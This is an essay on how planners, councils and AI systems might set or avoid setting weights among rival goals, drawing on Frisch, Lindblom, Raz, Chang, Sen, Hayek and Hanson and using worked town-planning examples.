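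### Problems that change with the solution

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, took the objection further in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had learned to solve. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. Planners would first have to know the possible solutions, because each one brings a different account of what is wrong.

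When the town council considers a wider road, the problem is too little space for cars. Then somebody suggests moving the secondary school out of the centre, and the question becomes why so many families have to drive there at the same time every morning. Now it matters whether children can walk to school by themselves, which was not on the council's list of goals and had no weight. Rittel and Webber add that a society with many outlooks has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so the expert cannot look up the right weights either.

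This is harder for Frisch to answer than the problem with the trade deficit. His expert can correct a number whenever the politicians complain about a result, but can't add a missing goal until somebody notices that it is missing. Rittel and Webber also doubted Lindblom's small steps, because a series of small improvements may not improve things overall. A town could widen one junction every year, with good reason each time, and end up with a centre that nobody would have chosen.

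Some decisions are less open than this. Charles Hitch, who worked at the research organisation RAND and is quoted by Lindblom, thought simple mathematical models could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision. The case for setting weights early is much stronger for bridge traffic than for foreign policy.

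### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on values

If people choose values and policies together, they may be able to agree on a policy while still disagreeing about why it is good. Lindblom's example is a group of officials who all support a sales tax for quite different reasons. According to *Muddling Through*, course notes from the University of Utah, the textbook method defines a good policy as the best means to an agreed end, while Lindblom's method typically defines it as one that analysts agree on, whether or not they share an end.

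Suppose the town's engineers find a new plan, D, that scores 75 for travel time and 70 for clean air. One councillor gives travel time a weight of 0.7, and another gives it 0.3.

| Plan | Scores for travel time and clean air | Total for the first councillor | Total for the second councillor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 40, 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 0, 100 | 30 | 70 |
| D | 75, 70 | 73.5 | 71.5 |

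Both councillors prefer D, so they could vote for it today. If the rules required them to agree on a weight first, they would have to argue over whether it should be 0.7 or 0.3, even though they would choose D either way.

Lindblom argued that such a requirement would endanger political stability. Two politicians can support the same tax cut, one as an end in itself and the other as a means to full employment. A government survives by using that agreement, and the requirement would force them to settle which of them is right about the purpose.

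Harry Farmer makes a similar argument about driverless cars in *The compromise of the machines*. He writes that liberal democracies try to settle policies without settling values, so that no group feels the majority has imposed its morality on everyone. This becomes impossible when engineers have to write a moral principle into a car, because choosing the policy then means choosing the principle. An official weight for the town would raise the same problem. The councillor who cares most about clean air would get the plan she wanted, but she would also have to accept a public statement that the town puts speed first.

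Frisch saw this exposure as an advantage because it would make parties face the consequences of what they stand for. Vagueness also has a drawback when no option suits both sides. If the council had only plans A, B and C, the two councillors would want different roads, and one of them would lose even if nobody wrote down a weight. Leaving the weight unstated would only make it harder for residents to see what the council had decided about their air.

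Agreement within a group can also harm people outside it. Lindblom answered that other decision makers will speak up for the values the first group ignored. In his example, a president and his advisers plan a big highway programme without considering the owners of toll roads, who then get changes made in Congress. Churches might respond years later, when they notice people driving on Sundays. This works best for people who have an organisation and can wait, since a correction ten years later would not give a family back the house that stood in the highway's path.

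A computer can make weights explicit without requiring everyone to agree on them. In the town, it could report that plan D wins for any weight on travel time between about 0.29 and 0.73. The two councillors would then see that their dispute doesn't affect this decision, and could leave it unsettled until one depends on it. Rowen's *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid* similarly describes the analyst's job as comparing alternative ends as well as the means to reach them.

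### Does Frisch's revision loop concede the point?

Suppose the minister from the halving example has finished the interview, and the computer finds that the economy can follow any of three paths.

| Path | Growth | Unemployment | Score at a rate of 0.4 | Score at a rate of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4% | 6% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 3% | 4% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Secure | 2.2% | 3% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

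With the rate of 0.4 from the interview, the computer recommends the fast path. The minister looks at the 6 per cent unemployment and asks for the middle path instead. The expert finds that any rate between 0.5 and 0.8 would put the middle path first, changes 0.4 to 0.6 and reruns the program, which now recommends the path the minister has already chosen.

Lindblom's point holds for this one decision, since the minister compared real alternatives and picked one, and the weight came from that choice. Frisch may not have minded, because he expected politicians to object and wanted parliament to debate both a function and its consequences. His weights are provisional until people have seen what they produce.

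Frisch could still say that the minister's values never changed and that the formula was too simple. In the interview, the minister treated a rise in unemployment from 3 to 6 per cent as equal to 1.2 points of growth. If the rise from 4 to 6 per cent accounts for more than 1 of those points, and the rise from 3 to 4 for less than 0.2, then preferring the middle path is consistent with the interview. The minister would then be more afraid of high unemployment than a constant rate allows, like the official who was frightened by the trade deficit.

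The expert could find out by asking the six interview questions again. If the minister gives the same answers, the formula needs a rate that rises with unemployment. If the answers differ, seeing the actual path has changed what the minister wants, as Lindblom would expect.

The following year's budget would be a harder test. If the revised function predicts which path the same politicians will accept, it has captured something stable, and parliament would have good reason to debate it. A function that the expert has to rewrite every year only records past choices. Frisch's lecture describes no such test. The test matters because an expert who can rewrite the function after every complaint can make almost any efficient path come first. The function doesn't limit politicians unless they agree to keep it for the next decision.

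### Asking for preferences during the search

Some planning programs build a faster version of Frisch's loop into the search. In an interactive method, people see one or two feasible plans and say which they prefer or what they would like to improve, and the program uses their answer to decide where to search next. This method does not need a complete set of weights at the start.

In the example with three paths, a minister who prefers the middle path to the fast one must value a point of unemployment at more than 0.5 points of growth. If the minister also prefers the middle path to the secure one, the value must be less than 0.8. These two choices narrow the range of possible rates without requiring the minister to name a weight or imagine a gift. If there were thousands of possible paths, the program could then concentrate on those that score well at rates in that range and offer the minister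 another pair to choose from.

This approach fits Lindblom's account of how people choose, and it saves computing because the program never has to find all the efficient plans. But people see only the plans their early answers lead to, so a careless first answer could rule out a whole group of plans before anyone has looked at them. The designer also chooses the starting plan, which may affect what people ask for next. The program should therefore let people go back and change an answer, and it could restart from a very different plan to test whether they end up with the same plan.

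### Showing the efficient plans first

The other approach is to find the Pareto-efficient plans before asking anyone about weights. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) describes an attempt to do this with members of the public. The EU-funded project built an online game around two policy problems, biofuels and paying for roads. Computer models first predicted how each possible policy would perform on each goal. Players then ranked the goals, and the game showed them the policy that best matched their ranking along with up to two worse ones. They could read about these policies and try to identify the best one.

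Tserpes designed it this way because he thought it unrealistic to expect citizens to pick a policy from a long technical list. He expected them to find it easier to say whether they cared more about food prices or carbon emissions. So although the computer worked out the efficient policies first, the players ranked their goals before seeing any of them.

Fifty-three people played a total of 241 times. In the biofuel game, the most popular ranking put carbon emissions and the cost of food joint first, with forests and biodiversity joint second. In the road game, the convenience of road users came first and air pollution came last. Players understood the ranking at once, but many struggled with the next step, which was to compare charts of how well each policy met each goal. This step ended up testing their ability to read charts. Explanations and guides helped only the most patient players.

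This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The players could state their priorities in advance, as Frisch's method requires, but they had trouble judging the policies themselves, which Lindblom thought came more naturally. However, Lindblom was writing about officials who compare a few familiar policies, while the players were newcomers looking at charts, so better explanations might have changed the result. A ranking that people find easy to give may also not match the policies they would accept. The sample was small and came largely from the project's own contacts. Four of the players seem to have played repeatedly to reach the top of the scoreboard, so the 241 games do not represent 241 separate opinions.

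A ranking also leaves out how much more one goal matters than another. Tserpes gives an example with four policies and three goals.

| Policy | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Policy 4 is not efficient, because policy 2 equals it on goal 1 and beats it on the others. If a player puts goal 2 first, the example ranks the policies by their scores on that goal, so policy 3 leads. By the same rule, a player who cared only slightly more about goal 1 than about the rest would get policy 1, which scores zero on goal 2. Most such players would probably prefer policy 2, and they might say so if they saw the whole table.

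Showing people everything works only while the table is short. Suppose a computer has 1,000 plans whose scores on each goal are random and unrelated. On average, about 7 plans will be Pareto-efficient with two goals, about 29 with three, and about 157 with five. With 17 goals, as many as Frisch's official listed, more than 990 will be efficient, because hardly any plan is beaten on all 17. Real scores are not random, so the numbers will differ, but somebody will usually have to cut a long list to the few plans a council has time to study. A program could pick plans that are as different from each other as possible, or let people set a minimum for one goal and see which plans disappear. Either way, the council should be able to ask for the plans the program left out.

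### Weights for decisions that nobody will review

Interactive methods and lists of efficient plans both require somebody to look at the plans before choosing one. This is reasonable for a new road or a national budget, but not for a program that resets a town's traffic lights every minute. The program needs its weights in advance, because no councillor will look at the possible outcomes before each reset.

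The council can still look at typical outcomes before it approves the weights. It could run the program on a simulated rush hour, a school morning and an ambulance call, and revise the weights until it accepts the results in all three. The University of Utah's notes on Lindblom recommend that a programme include measures of success and fixed points for review and change from the start. For the traffic lights, the council could record waiting times at every crossing and set a date to reconsider the weights after the first winter. If pedestrians outside the hospital were waiting four minutes to cross, the council could then decide whether that was too long.

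## Can rival values be measured on one scale?

A planner that gives every option a single score treats journey times, clean air and human lives as amounts of the same thing. Some philosophers object that certain values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. If they are right, some choices have no correct set of weights for a council or a computer to find.

Options that serve very different values can still be easy to rank, as when a town must choose between safe drinking water and a new park bench. But people can't rank some pairs of options even when they know a great deal about both. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is the choice between a successful career as a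 lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the town has one empty site and enough money for either a museum or a clinic. Residents study the forecasts for both, and neither building seems better, so the choice looks like a tie. Then the architect finds room for one more gallery in the museum at no extra cost.

The larger museum is clearly better than the original museum. If the original museum and the clinic were exactly equal, the larger museum would also have to be better than the clinic. But many residents would say it isn't, because one more gallery hardly settles a choice between art and medicine. So the original museum and the clinic were not exactly equal.

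Critics doubt the residents' judgement about the larger museum, because one building may in fact be better and the residents may not know enough to see which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the student's choice would be hard even with a perfect forecast of both futures. This argument relies on an intuition, and a critic who doesn't share it can resist the conclusion.

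Other critics blame the vagueness of the word "better". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the larger museum is better than the clinic. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument then fails, because it requires that claim to be definitely false. The philosopher John Broome also explains these cases by vagueness, but Gustafsson rejects the principle on which Broome's argument depends.

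Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that neither the museum nor the clinic is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", which she considers a fourth way for two options to compare. Her argument can be made with a series of museums, each slightly worse than the last, ending with a leaking shed that holds three stuffed birds. The clinic is clearly better than the shed, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks one small change of a single kind can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, every museum in the series is comparable with the clinic, including the original. The weakness is that a similar argument seems to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference.

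### What happens when a planner must give one number

A planner that gives each option a single total can't represent the residents' view. If it gives the museum and the clinic different totals, it ranks a pair that the residents can't rank. If it gives both 60 points, the extra gallery might raise the museum to 61, which would rank it above the clinic. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any two totals are either equal or unequal.

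Wang calls this the identification problem and argues that a list of Pareto-efficient options doesn't solve it. Such a list includes both the museum and the clinic, but it also includes pairs of options that anyone could rank. His extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better on one goal, so both are Pareto-efficient.

A program that learns weights from people's choices has a related problem. Somebody who goes on holiday to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it at random because they had no preference, or found the choice hard and thought about it until they came to prefer Lisbon. The booking is the same in all three cases. A survey could add "incommensurable" as a possible answer, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell it apart from "equal" or "not sure".

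How much this matters depends on the decision. Wang points out that older computer programs had the same limitation and people were mostly content with them. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. But a council choosing a building has months to think, and a result of 61 to 60 would wrongly suggest that the evidence favoured the museum.

### Chang on AI and hard choices

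In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang would allow machines to make decisions. Algorithms already decide who qualifies for a mortgage, and she expects more such algorithms. She proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options that are on a par. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she wants the machine to present these choices to people, who settle them by commitment.

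Chang's theory distinguishes reasons that people find in the facts from reasons that they create by committing themselves. The forecasts for the museum and the clinic don't settle the choice, but if the council commits the town to caring for its sick, it creates a new reason to build the clinic and to stay with that decision later. Chang therefore holds that nobody should settle a hard choice by tossing a coin merely because neither option is better. She allows a coin toss when the options are incomparable, or when the difficulty comes from uncertainty or vagueness. A machine could therefore pick at random under some explanations of the museum case, but would have to ask people under Chang's.

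Wang also believes hard choices exist, but thinks it is appropriate to toss a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. He thinks whether people need to deliberate depends on how much is at stake. He also criticises Chang for not specifying which kinds of AI she means, or what harm follows when a machine fails to notice a hard choice.

Chang has since begun to work with engineers. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build programs that flag hard choices, using simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, for example, a program would refer two very different candidates to the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most for the post, and that decision would change how the program handles later candidates. A project on this scale can test whether the idea works in software, but not whether it would help governments make better decisions.

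Commitment is also harder for a town than for a person choosing between law and music, because a council that chooses the clinic also commits the residents who wanted a museum.

### Neurath's plans without a common unit

The economist and philosopher Otto Neurath applied a similar idea to whole economies. He wanted socialist planners to use physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal and numbers of homes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Otto Neurath* reports that he rejected any "abstract and universal unit of calculation" and held that social welfare has several parts that can't be reduced to one. Experts would draw up alternative plans, and people would debate which future they wanted.

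Ludwig von Mises, an economist who defended markets, called calculation in kind "worthless" in *Human Action*, because nobody can add or subtract quantities of different kinds. As *Commensurability and beyond* (Greenwood, 2006) explains, Mises accepted that some values have no price. His objection was that planners needed money to compare the means of production. To build the clinic without waste, for example, the town must compare brick with steel and builders' time with machine time. Prices help with thousands of such comparisons, but they don't show how much a clinic is worth compared with a museum. Mises's argument is therefore much stronger against planning production without prices than against Neurath's claim that the goals themselves have no common unit.

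Aaron Benanav revived Neurath's case in *Beyond Capitalism–I* (*New Left Review*, 2025; published in Spanish as *Más allá del capitalismo—1*). He argues that capitalism organises production around profit and treats every other goal as an afterthought. A socialist economy that only maximised output would, in his view, repeat the mistake, because any single measure oversimplifies what people need. Benanav wants citizens to negotiate their priorities politically and revise them as their values change. He cites the economist Joan Martínez-Alier, who wrote that people can compare alternatives rationally without a common unit.

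Benanav doesn't think Neurath had a workable system. The calculations were far too large, even for one plan, and Neurath never explained which institutions would turn people's values into decisions about investment. Computers have made the calculations easier, but they don't provide those institutions.

It is also unclear how citizens could set priorities without something like weights. Benanav complained that Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, had misrepresented the scheme as one in which society fixes its weights in advance. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov denies having said this and points out that Benanav himself often writes of the need to "weigh" aims, including incommensurable ones. Citizens can weigh aims without a formula, as a jury weighs evidence, but a planner can't carry out that kind of weighing until somebody turns it into instructions.

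### Rights as limits

Some values may not belong among the goals. Suppose illegal wood stoves are polluting the town, and the police could find them by searching homes without a warrant. If residents have a right against such searches, the usual view is that the town may not trade it for cleaner air. A program can enforce a limit, as in the earlier example of a minimum clean-air score. Using a very large weight instead would not have the same effect.

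Suppose a program subtracts 1,000 points for each illegal search and adds 1 point for each household that gets cleaner air. It will approve an illegal search that gives 1,001 households cleaner air. Raising the penalty to a million points only raises the number of households needed. If the program instead has a fixed limit that forbids illegal searches, it will reject the search however many households would benefit.

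A limit can also apply to the town's own conduct, whereas a weight usually applies to the total amount of harm. Suppose one illegal police search would stop a landlord's agents from breaking into two other homes. A program that gives privacy a huge weight would recommend the search, because one home would be violated instead of two. A limit on what the police may do, which philosophers call a side constraint, would forbid it.

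A right also differs from a value that always comes first. The philosopher James Griffin used "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If privacy trumped health, the town would have to spend its last pound on slightly better locks before spending anything on a clinic. A right against illegal searches requires much less, since the police can respect it by staying out. Trumping still produces a ranking, so it isn't incommensurability in Raz's sense either.

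Limits are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any road carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so a rule that the town may never risk a death would forbid almost every road. Somebody has to decide how much risk breaks the rule, and that decision requires some of the weighing that the limit was supposed to avoid.

Programmers can also turn a limit into a weight by accident, as happened with the banned measures in Barnett and colleagues' planner.

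### Does everyone weigh anyway?

The main reply to all these arguments is that nobody can avoid trade-offs. If the council builds the clinic, it gives up the museum, and its choice implies that the clinic was worth at least as much. Economists can infer implicit weights from such decisions. On this view, a council that refuses to state its weights still has them, and the refusal makes them harder for residents to see and criticise.

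This reply is right about the consequences. A town that refuses to put a price on life still decides which dangerous junctions to repair. But an analyst can infer only a minimum or a maximum weight from one decision, and the limits inferred from several decisions may conflict. Suppose the council spends £3 million on a road crossing that should save one life, and in the same year rejects a £1 million flood barrier that should also save one life. The first decision implies that a life is worth at least £3 million and the second that it is worth no more than £1 million, so the council did not apply a single value to both.

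The inconsistency is still worth knowing about, because if the town has three places that need such a barrier, the money for the crossing could have saved three lives instead of one. The council might answer that the crossing matters more because it protects children on their way to school. An analyst could then add a separate weight for children. But with enough extra weights, an analyst can make almost any series of decisions look consistent, and the weights are then of little use for predicting what the council will do next.

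An inferred rate also may not be the reason anyone voted as they did. One councillor may have voted for the crossing to keep an election promise, another because of a petition, and a third because she thought the law required it, without any of them comparing pounds with lives. The rate describes the effect of their votes, which may be a good reason to reconsider, but it doesn't show that they valued lives at that rate or that the next council should.

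Raz describes a choice that we would misunderstand if we inferred an exchange rate from it. A person is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month and indignantly refuses. According to Raz, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it means to have such a relationship, whereas an economist might conclude that the person values a month together more than the money. Raz doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, or that people who choose money are irrational. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions such as marriage, but a person can still refuse sincerely without having a secret price.

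The case for stating weights is therefore strongest when officials repeatedly trade the same things against each other, as with money and road deaths. Inconsistent decisions in such cases save fewer lives than the same money could, and a stated rate helps officials notice the inconsistency. For a single choice between a museum and a clinic, a stated rate may be more precise than anybody's values.

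### Sen's partial orderings

A planner can do useful work without a complete ranking. The economist Amartya Sen defended partial orderings, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. He also distinguished two standards for a justified choice: optimization, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, and maximization, which requires only that no other option be better. If the museum and the clinic are incommensurable, neither meets the first standard but both can meet the second, so the council may choose either. Leaving the site empty would fail both standards if either building is better than nothing.

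To apply this idea to weights, people first agree on an acceptable range. The planner then discards an option only if another option beats it under every weight in the range. Suppose the council agrees that health should get between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight, and culture the rest.

| Option | Scores for health and culture | Total with 0.4 on health | Total with 0.5 on health | Total with 0.6 on health |
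|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 80, 20 | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Museum | 20, 80 | 56 | 50 | 44 |
| Larger museum | 22, 82 | 58 | 52 | 46 |
| Opera house | 0, 90 | 54 | 45 | 36 |
| Sports hall | 45, 35 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

Under every weight in the agreed range, the larger museum beats the original museum and the opera house, and the clinic beats the sports hall. That leaves two options, the clinic and the larger museum. A Pareto test would have left four, because it would also have kept the opera house and the sports hall. As the residents thought it should, the extra gallery improves the museum without making it better than the clinic. The original museum would need to gain more than 12 points on both goals to beat the clinic under every acceptable weight.

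The planner must compare options in pairs, not just list the winner under each weight. For example, if the weight on travel time can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, Plan B is never the best of the town's three road plans. But neither Plan A nor Plan C beats it at every weight in that range, so it stays on the list and the council can still choose it as a compromise.

Wang proposes a similar design for AI. The program would contain several scoring formulas with slightly different weights and report a preference only when all of them agree. Otherwise, it would flag a hard choice. He presents this as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single formula.

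Wang also describes a real case in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. The researchers identified the rules that were worse than others on these measures and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers choose a rule, a computer can apply it to every new organ without their further input.

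Choosing the range of acceptable weights is itself a value judgement, and small changes to the range can decide the result. If the council narrowed the range for health to between 0.4 and 0.5, the larger museum would beat the clinic outright. A planner should therefore report how far the range would have to move before its list changed.

A partial ordering can also let a council end up with a worse result. Suppose the council approves the larger museum, then switches to the clinic, which is no worse. A year later it switches to the original museum, which is no worse than the clinic. Each step was permissible, but the town has lost a gallery and gained nothing. Chang answers that a commitment gives people a reason not to keep switching. Broome thinks people may change their minds even if they end up worse off, as long as they disown the earlier choice. A planner could help by recording the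 plans the council has given up and warning it before it accepts anything worse than one of them.

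## Who has a claim to set the weights?

Even a planner that works with a range of weights, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for health, needs somebody to set the range. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) note in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that this dispute is old, with Plato wanting experts to settle conflicts between values and others arguing for involving the public. A town with an automated planner has at least five candidates: the experts who forecast the effects, its elected officials, the people a plan affects most, the whole public, and the company that wrote the program.

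### Experts

Experts know the most about what a plan will do, and a person who misunderstands the effects may put a high weight on something harmful. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson blames much of the gap between rich and poor countries on policies that hurt nearly everyone. He adds that well-informed people typically had good reasons to oppose those policies beforehand.

But an engineer can know what a road will do to the air without knowing how much clean air is worth. Hanson also objects on practical grounds that experts in power might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most.

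In the experts' defence, many disputes about weights turn out to be disputes about facts. If a councillor gives clean air a low weight because she thinks exhaust fumes are harmless, a doctor can correct her.

But experts may not want to set the weights. In 2016 a German committee began drafting guidelines for automated vehicles. Awad and colleagues found its rules specific where hardly anyone would object, such as the ban on choosing between victims by age or gender. The committee hedged on harder questions, prohibiting offsetting victims against one another but then saying that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It was just as unclear about how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. Awad and colleagues sympathise, because committing to one side of such a trade-off is a large responsibility for a few experts.

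### Hayek's missing scale of values

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that experts would end up setting the weights whether or not anyone had chosen them to. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he attacked governments that direct a whole economy by a single plan. He argued that to choose between all possible plans, a government would need a complete scale of values that ranks every need of every person.

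Hayek held that only individuals have scales of values and that society has no shared one. He argued that people in a free society have never had to agree on how much one person's housing matters against another's schooling, so they have either no view or conflicting views. No one could take in everybody's needs, so each person's scale covers only a small part of what society needs.

People who disagree about aims may still vote for a plan, because each expects it to bring prosperity. Hayek compared them to a group who commit to a journey without agreeing where to go. A parliament can find a majority when it chooses among a few alternatives, but there may be no majority for any one of a thousand possible plans. It can't write the plan clause by clause either, since the parts have to fit together. It therefore hands the work to experts, and only they know enough to see which aims conflict.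 When they decide those conflicts, they impose their own scale of values on everyone else.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim believed that a parliament able to keep a few state controls in check could do the same with many. Hayek quoted him and answered that parliament can supervise experts only if it has first agreed on the aim. Otherwise it must accept or reject a finished plan as a whole, and its real power is limited to choosing the people in charge.

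This is a serious objection to Frisch's hope that parliament would negotiate one preference function for the whole country. Faster computers wouldn't resolve it, because parliament would still have to reach an agreement. The objection is much weaker when a town is choosing among three or four road plans, the kind of limited choice on which Hayek thought majorities could form.

His forecast that planning leads to dictatorship has also held up poorly in its broad form. He thought a state that controlled more than half of national income would indirectly control almost everything. Governments in several European democracies, including France, have since spent more than half of national income and kept free elections. But much of that money goes to pensioners and others who spend it as they like, so these countries are not planned economies in his sense.

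Hayek preferred to leave such choices to individuals wherever people disagree. That works for bread and shoes, but not for the air in the town centre, which all the residents share. If the council does nothing, it still accepts the existing level of pollution.

### Elected officials

Elected officials have a claim to set the weights because voters authorise them to decide and can later remove them. But an election covers dozens of issues, so a councillor could keep her seat despite using a weight that most residents would reject. Many residents also don't vote. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) cites evidence that electoral participation has fallen worldwide since the 1980s.

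Voters can still punish a bad result without knowing the weight behind it. If the new road pollutes the air, they can vote out the councillors who chose it. They need to know who those councillors were, which is a good reason for the council to vote on the weights in public instead of leaving them in a consultant's spreadsheet.

Existing law is another way to use the authority of elected officials. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human aims and values. Laws have the advantage of being public and already passed by legislators with the authority to do so. But a law is more likely to set a maximum level of pollution than to specify how many minutes of travel a tonne of pollution is worth.

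### Hanson's futarchy

Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives would still decide values but would no longer predict the effects of policies. They would define a measure of national welfare and check afterwards how the country had done on it. Traders in betting markets would predict which policies would raise the measure. A proposal would become law if market prices clearly showed that traders expected it to raise the measure.

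Suppose the town used this system to decide whether to build a new road. In one market, traders buy a contract that will pay £1 for each point of the town's welfare score in ten years, but only if the town builds the road. In the other, the contract pays only if the town doesn't build it. Once the town decides, the market cancels the contracts whose condition wasn't met and refunds the traders. If the prices are £62 with the road and £58 without it, traders expect the road to add 4 points, and the town builds it.

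The welfare measure still needs weights. Suppose traders think the road will raise the town's income score by 12 points and lower its health score by 4. If income and health each have a weight of 0.5, welfare rises by 4 points. With weights of 0.2 on income and 0.8 on health, it falls by 0.8 points, and the town rejects the road on the same forecasts. Hanson suggests that representatives could start from national income and add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. They would then have to agree on how much each counts, which Hayek thought they could not do.

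Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that he wants to change only the second. The two overlap in several places, though. Traders have no reason to care about noise if the measure omits it, so a mistake in the list of values leads to a mistake in policy. The seemingly technical choice of a ten-year date is also partly a value judgment, because it affects how much harm after the tenth year counts.

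The overlap grows if people discover what they value by looking at particular policies, as Lindblom believed. Representatives would then want to amend the measure after an unpleasant surprise, and they could, because Hanson gives them the power to manage it. But traders who expect an amendment before their bets pay out have to predict what the politicians will do as well as the road's effects, so the price no longer reflects only their forecast of those effects.

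Hanson has some evidence that betting markets forecast well. Racetrack odds beat racing experts, orange juice prices improve on government weather forecasts, and markets inside Hewlett Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. In each case, people agreed on what would count as a correct forecast. This record supports using markets to predict pollution, but it isn't evidence that a legislature could write a satisfactory measure of welfare. Hanson describes futarchy as untried. His longer article, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through 33 design issues.

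### The people affected

A family living beside the new road has a strong claim to be heard because it will breathe the fumes every day, while a driver passes through in a minute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that disagreement over how an AI system operates is most dangerous when the system places substantial burdens on other people.

But almost everyone in the town is affected to some degree, and their claims differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on Broome's theory of fairness, argues for respecting claims in proportion to their strength and for adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. For example, if two families need the only vacant flat and one has a claim twice as strong, a lottery could give that family a two-in-three chance. This gives the weaker claim some weight, but somebody must first decide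 how much stronger the other claim is.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a general rule about who has a claim to set the weights would raise the further question of who may write the rule. The council could also protect the affected families without letting them control the weights. It could give them a hearing, compensate them, or set a pollution limit that no saving in travel time can override.

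### The public at large

The argument for letting the public set the weights is that nobody's values count for more than anyone else's. Equal votes reflect this, and majority voting lets more people live under rules they have supported. Awad and colleagues list three objections: irrelevant details can sway people's answers, a majority can impose its interests on a minority, and many people know too little about the issue. They cite the philosopher John Dewey's reply that the public can contribute usefully if communication is clear. This mainly addresses the third objection. Even with clear communication, 9,000 drivers could still outvote 300 families who live beside the road.

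The people who take part may also be a small share of the public. Abia and colleagues describe participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money. Paris has one of the most successful schemes, but its 137,622 participants in 2023 were only about 6.5 per cent of the population. Some studies suggest that participants are usually wealthier than other residents. The sums are also often small. New York's scheme had $30 million in 2023, compared with a total city budget of $106 billion.

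Awad and colleagues want to learn from the public's choices without asking anyone to state a weight. In their example, a patient refuses medicine and a care robot must either accept the refusal or notify the doctor. People score each action on preventing harm, bringing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy, and say which action is right. A program then searches for a rule that fits all their answers. In the example, the resulting rule is that the robot notifies the doctor if doing so prevents any additional harm, or if it brings at least two more units of benefit while reducing autonomy by no more than one unit.

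People can read and criticise such a rule, which they can't do with a hidden weight. But the learning method starts from cases where people agree on both the scores and the right action, so it can extend an agreement to new cases but has no examples to learn from when residents are evenly split.

### The program's makers

A program needs an objective, so its makers will supply one if nobody else does. They can argue that they understand the program best and that a reasonable default is better than a delay. Some of them would be glad to hand over the choice. But no resident authorised them, and the council may never consider a default that looks technical. For instance, the weights in the AI Economist's "equality times productivity" gave no value to the richest worker's coins, and an official could easily have missed that.

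Makers also influence a system's values through their choice of method. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward. This probably makes it easier to build in moral theories that maximise something, such as total happiness, than theories based on rights. A council that bought such a system might be unable to add a right to it, even if the council could adjust every weight.

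Many AI companies have tried to draw on other people's values. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways to do this: crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and giving the system a written constitution. They argue that none makes a morally controversial answer legitimate where people reasonably disagree. A council could still use the weights set by a system's maker as a first draft, provided the maker publishes them and the council can change them.

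### Could the machine infer the weights?

If no group of people has an undisputed claim to set the weights, one alternative is to have a computer infer them from what people already do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by assuming that observed behaviour serves some goal and calculating which objective would make that behaviour the best choice.

Gabriel explains that the result is unreliable because many different objectives fit the same behaviour, as with the holiday in Lisbon, and choosing between them requires controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also provides little evidence about rare situations such as emergencies, where the right weights may matter most.

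Even if a computer could infer people's preferences perfectly, a moral problem would remain. People choose things that harm them, and some want to harm or control others. Sen pointed out that people who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they have learned to expect little. A planning system that learned from the habits of a neglected district might treat its residents as if they didn't mind bad air.

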